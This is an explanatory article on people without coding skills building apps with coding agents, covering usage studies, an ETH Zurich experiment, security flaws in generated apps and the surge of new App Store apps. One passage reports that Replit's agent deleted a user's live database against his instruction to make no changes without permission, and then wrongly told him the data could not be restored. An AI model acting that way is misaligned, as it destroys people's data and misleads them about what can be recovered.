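People who can't code can now build working apps, and many do. However, they often can't tell whether an app is safe, and finding an audience hasn't become easier.

### Who uses coding agents

The account totals that Lovable and Replit publish don't show how many of their users can program. Masad claimed in February 2025 that 75% of Replit's customers never write a line of code, but some of those customers may know how to program.

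OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly users of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts between August 2025 and early June 2026.

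Growth was from a small base, and "non-developer" here describes how someone uses Codex rather than whether they can code. An automated classifier labels each request, treating all software development as developer activity, and each user gets their most common label over 30 days. A florist who spends a month building an app with Codex would count as a developer, and a programmer who mostly uses it to edit memos as a non-developer. Much of the growth probably comes from office work such as documents and spreadsheets.

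Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is more informative because it classifies people by occupation. Anthropic used a model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and infer each user's job. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a "verified success" 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A success counted as verified if the user seemed to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. With partial successes included, the rates were 89% and 88%.

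Understanding the task made a bigger difference. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. These levels describe knowledge of the task, not of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

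These results are encouraging for non-programmers, but many scientists and analysts outside the software industry can code, and people who choose a tool like Claude Code are probably more technical than their colleagues. They also choose their own tasks, which may be easier than a programmer's.

### An experiment with the code hidden

A laboratory experiment avoids the last problem by giving everyone the same tasks. Sverrir Thorgeirsson and two colleagues at ETH Zurich recruited 100 university students for *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. The students explored finished apps, then tried to reproduce or extend them by instructing Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They never saw any code. The researchers gave them no written description of the apps, because they could have pasted it into the chat.

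Two of the three tasks were realistic and involved a scheduler and a meal planner. The third used a toy app with meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't infer the app's purpose. One of the researchers scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

The students also took a computer science test, wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert, and solved reasoning puzzles. All three results predicted vibe coding scores to some extent (a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one):

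| Measure | Correlation with vibe coding score | After adjusting for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science knowledge | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Computer science and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, so most of the difference between students had other causes.

Computer science knowledge may have helped students break a problem into parts or find the right words for what they wanted. It can't have helped them read or repair the code, which was hidden. Students who used chatbots more often scored slightly worse (correlation −0.26), so experience with chatbots doesn't seem to be the explanation.

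Every participant had completed an introductory computer science course and had used a language model for programming, so the implications for people with no training are uncertain. Complete beginners would probably do worse than these students, who averaged 0.45 out of 1. Newer models would presumably raise everyone's scores and might narrow the gap. The writing result is more hopeful for beginners, since many people who can't program write clearly.

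### A school-trips app and the "prompt spiral"

Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 in Bucharest and had no background in software development. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she made an app for managing school trips with Google AI Studio, a website that can build apps from descriptions. She wrote a detailed description in Romanian, covering schools, classes, pupils, trips and payments. About seven minutes later she had a web app in excellent Romanian, with plausible sample data. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, needed about four hours to build a version in Microsoft Access.

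The two then spent more than 24 hours testing the AI-built app. They found that it enforced many of the rules correctly, such as never enrolling a child twice in the same class, but it also had a lot of bugs:

- The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, including one in the future.
- The app accepted a trip in the year 1.
- A class could have two identical trips to the same place on the same day.
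- The list of pupils who owed money also included those who had paid.
- In a table of trip totals, a missing heading shifted all the others over the wrong columns.

A teacher can spot all of these on the screen because she knows how school trips work. This fits Anthropic's finding that knowledge of the task matters more than having a software job.

Mancas and Mancas go too far in treating this case as proof that almost anybody can vibe code. Cristina Mancas had just completed a Google course on AI, in which she made more than 20 other things, and Christian Mancas added four technical requirements to her description of the app, partly to prevent serious bugs. They do not report testing whether a stranger could access the data, which would include children's names and birth dates if the app were used for real pupils.

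Other people get stuck before they have an app worth testing. In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues analyzed 134 Reddit and LinkedIn discussions of vibe coding and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. One complaint was the "prompt spiral", in which the agent keeps offering a fix that has already failed. Vibe coders recommended starting a new conversation when quality drops.

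One of the interviewees who complained about such repetition had eight years of programming experience and could have read the code as a last resort. A beginner can't, so the repetition is presumably worse for them. But this is hard to confirm, because only one of the 11 interviewees had never programmed before.

### Failures that the builder can't see

The best-known failure of an app builder was easy to notice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was making an app with Replit when its agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it himself.

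Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating each app's development database from its live one, so that an agent's experiments can't damage real data. Professional programmers routinely keep the two separate, but a beginner has no reason to know to do so. Replit also added a mode for discussing plans without changing any code.

A flaw in apps made with Lovable was much less visible. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about 10%, strangers could access private data such as names, email addresses and secret keys for other services. The cause was missing or faulty row-level security, the same kind of mistake as the loose rule on the hairdresser's bookings table.

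Palmer works for a competitor of Lovable, but the flaw was real, and the public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-48757. The entry includes Lovable's objection that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data, though this is hard for people who chose Lovable because they can't code.

Lovable had added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule worked. The hairdresser's `true` rule would therefore have passed.

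Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, had a similar fault. In early February 2026, days after it went viral, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database, including 1.5 million access tokens for agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of hearing from Wiz.

A builder who can't read code is unlikely to notice a hole like this. As with the hairdresser's calendar, nothing looks wrong on the screen, especially from the owner's account, which is supposed to have access to everything. The builder can ask the agent whether the app is secure, but can't check the answer. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, describes the same problem. It also found more reports of prototypes than of apps in real use, which may have limited the harm so far.

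*SWE-chat* (2026) is a broader dataset, but it covers real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers, not beginners. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved to the project. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the agents' code had more security vulnerabilities than the human-written code, and that developers kept only 44% of the agents' code, discarding or replacing the rest. This suggests that beginners' apps could be worse, since someone who can't read code has little basis for rejecting any of it. Repeating Palmer's scan on apps from the current builders would test this more directly.

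### More apps, hardly more downloads

The App Store is filling up quickly. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, relays estimates that the analytics company Sensor Tower gave to The New York Times:

| Period | New apps | Change on a year earlier | Downloads of all apps | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 600,000 | +30% | 35.4 billion | +3% |
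| First half of 2026 | About 560,000 | About +100% | 17.6 billion | +2% |

At the current rate, 2026 will easily pass the 2016 record of 890,000 new apps, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. That may be right, but download estimates don't show whether an app's developer can code, and professionals also release more apps when agents help them.

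*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) similarly found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. According to Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), the researchers ruled out the possibility that a few big hits had drawn users away from other apps. There were no new hits, and a growing share of new apps had fewer than ten ratings or 100 downloads after three months.

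The same paper includes data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where they store and share code. Autonomous agents increased the number of code changes these programmers saved by 180%, but the number of finished releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues argue that the work people still have to do limits how much gets released. A non-programmer also has to test an app, polish it and find out what people want.

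AI hasn't made it easier to get into the top 100, because it has made apps easier to build for everyone. An app gets in by having more downloads than its rivals, and the number of places stays the same however many apps there are. If the number of new apps doubles and the total downloads they share stay the same, the average new app gets half as many. A successful idea is also easier to copy. If the original maker and a rival can each build the app in a weekend, the advantage goes to whoever has more of what AI hasn't made easier to get, such as Downey's followers or a company's advertising budget.

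The State of AI Report's prediction needed only one non-programmer to succeed, and the chance of that can rise even as each app's chance falls. Suppose 100 new apps reach the chart each year, every new app has the same chance, and non-programmers make 5% of new apps. They would then have five apps on the chart. If the number of new apps doubles and non-programmers' share rises to 30%, each app's chance is halved, but non-programmers have 30 apps on the chart. These shares are invented, and equal chances are unrealistic, but the example shows how an app like DualShot Recorder could reach number one in a year when most new apps went almost unnoticed.

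### Apple's response

Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store's review process until 2016, warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malware through. Developers have complained on Apple's forums that approval now takes longer. Sellers reports that an Apple spokesman, Peter Ajemian, said the surge was straining the review process, but TechSpot reports that Apple denied any slowdown. Ajemian's quoted words fit the denial better. He said that Apple reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours and is "thrilled to see a new generation of developers".

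Apple tightened its review guidelines on copycats in November 2025, banning apps from using another developer's icon, brand or product name in their icon or name without permission. An older rule, from 2017, rejects apps made with a template or app-generation service unless the person or business behind the content submits them. A hairdresser could therefore submit a generated booking app under the salon's developer account, but the service that generated it couldn't submit thousands of salon apps under its own. Both rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

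Apple has been stricter with iPhone apps that are themselves tools for building apps. In March 2026 it reportedly held up updates to Replit's app under a longstanding rule against apps that download code to change what they do. This affects building apps on a phone but doesn't affect publishing apps built elsewhere.

### Apps for one person or one workplace

Downloads may be the wrong measure for many of these apps. Cristina Mancas made hers for herself and her colleagues, and it would be a success if a few teachers used it. One Reddit commenter in the study by Pimenova and colleagues had five tools running on their own computer that all solved problems, though none was "remotely shippable". Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts. Inside OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that business staff did with Codex was coding or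 engineering. Little of this work would ever appear in an app store, and much of it would have been too small to hire a programmer for before coding agents existed.

This is a good argument against judging vibe coding by the App Store, but the download figures still matter, because most people who go through Apple's review presumably want strangers to find their app. Some makers may publish an app just to keep using it, since without a paid developer account, an app they install on their own phone stops working after seven days. An app with three downloads could therefore be a failure, or it could have been made only for the maker's family.
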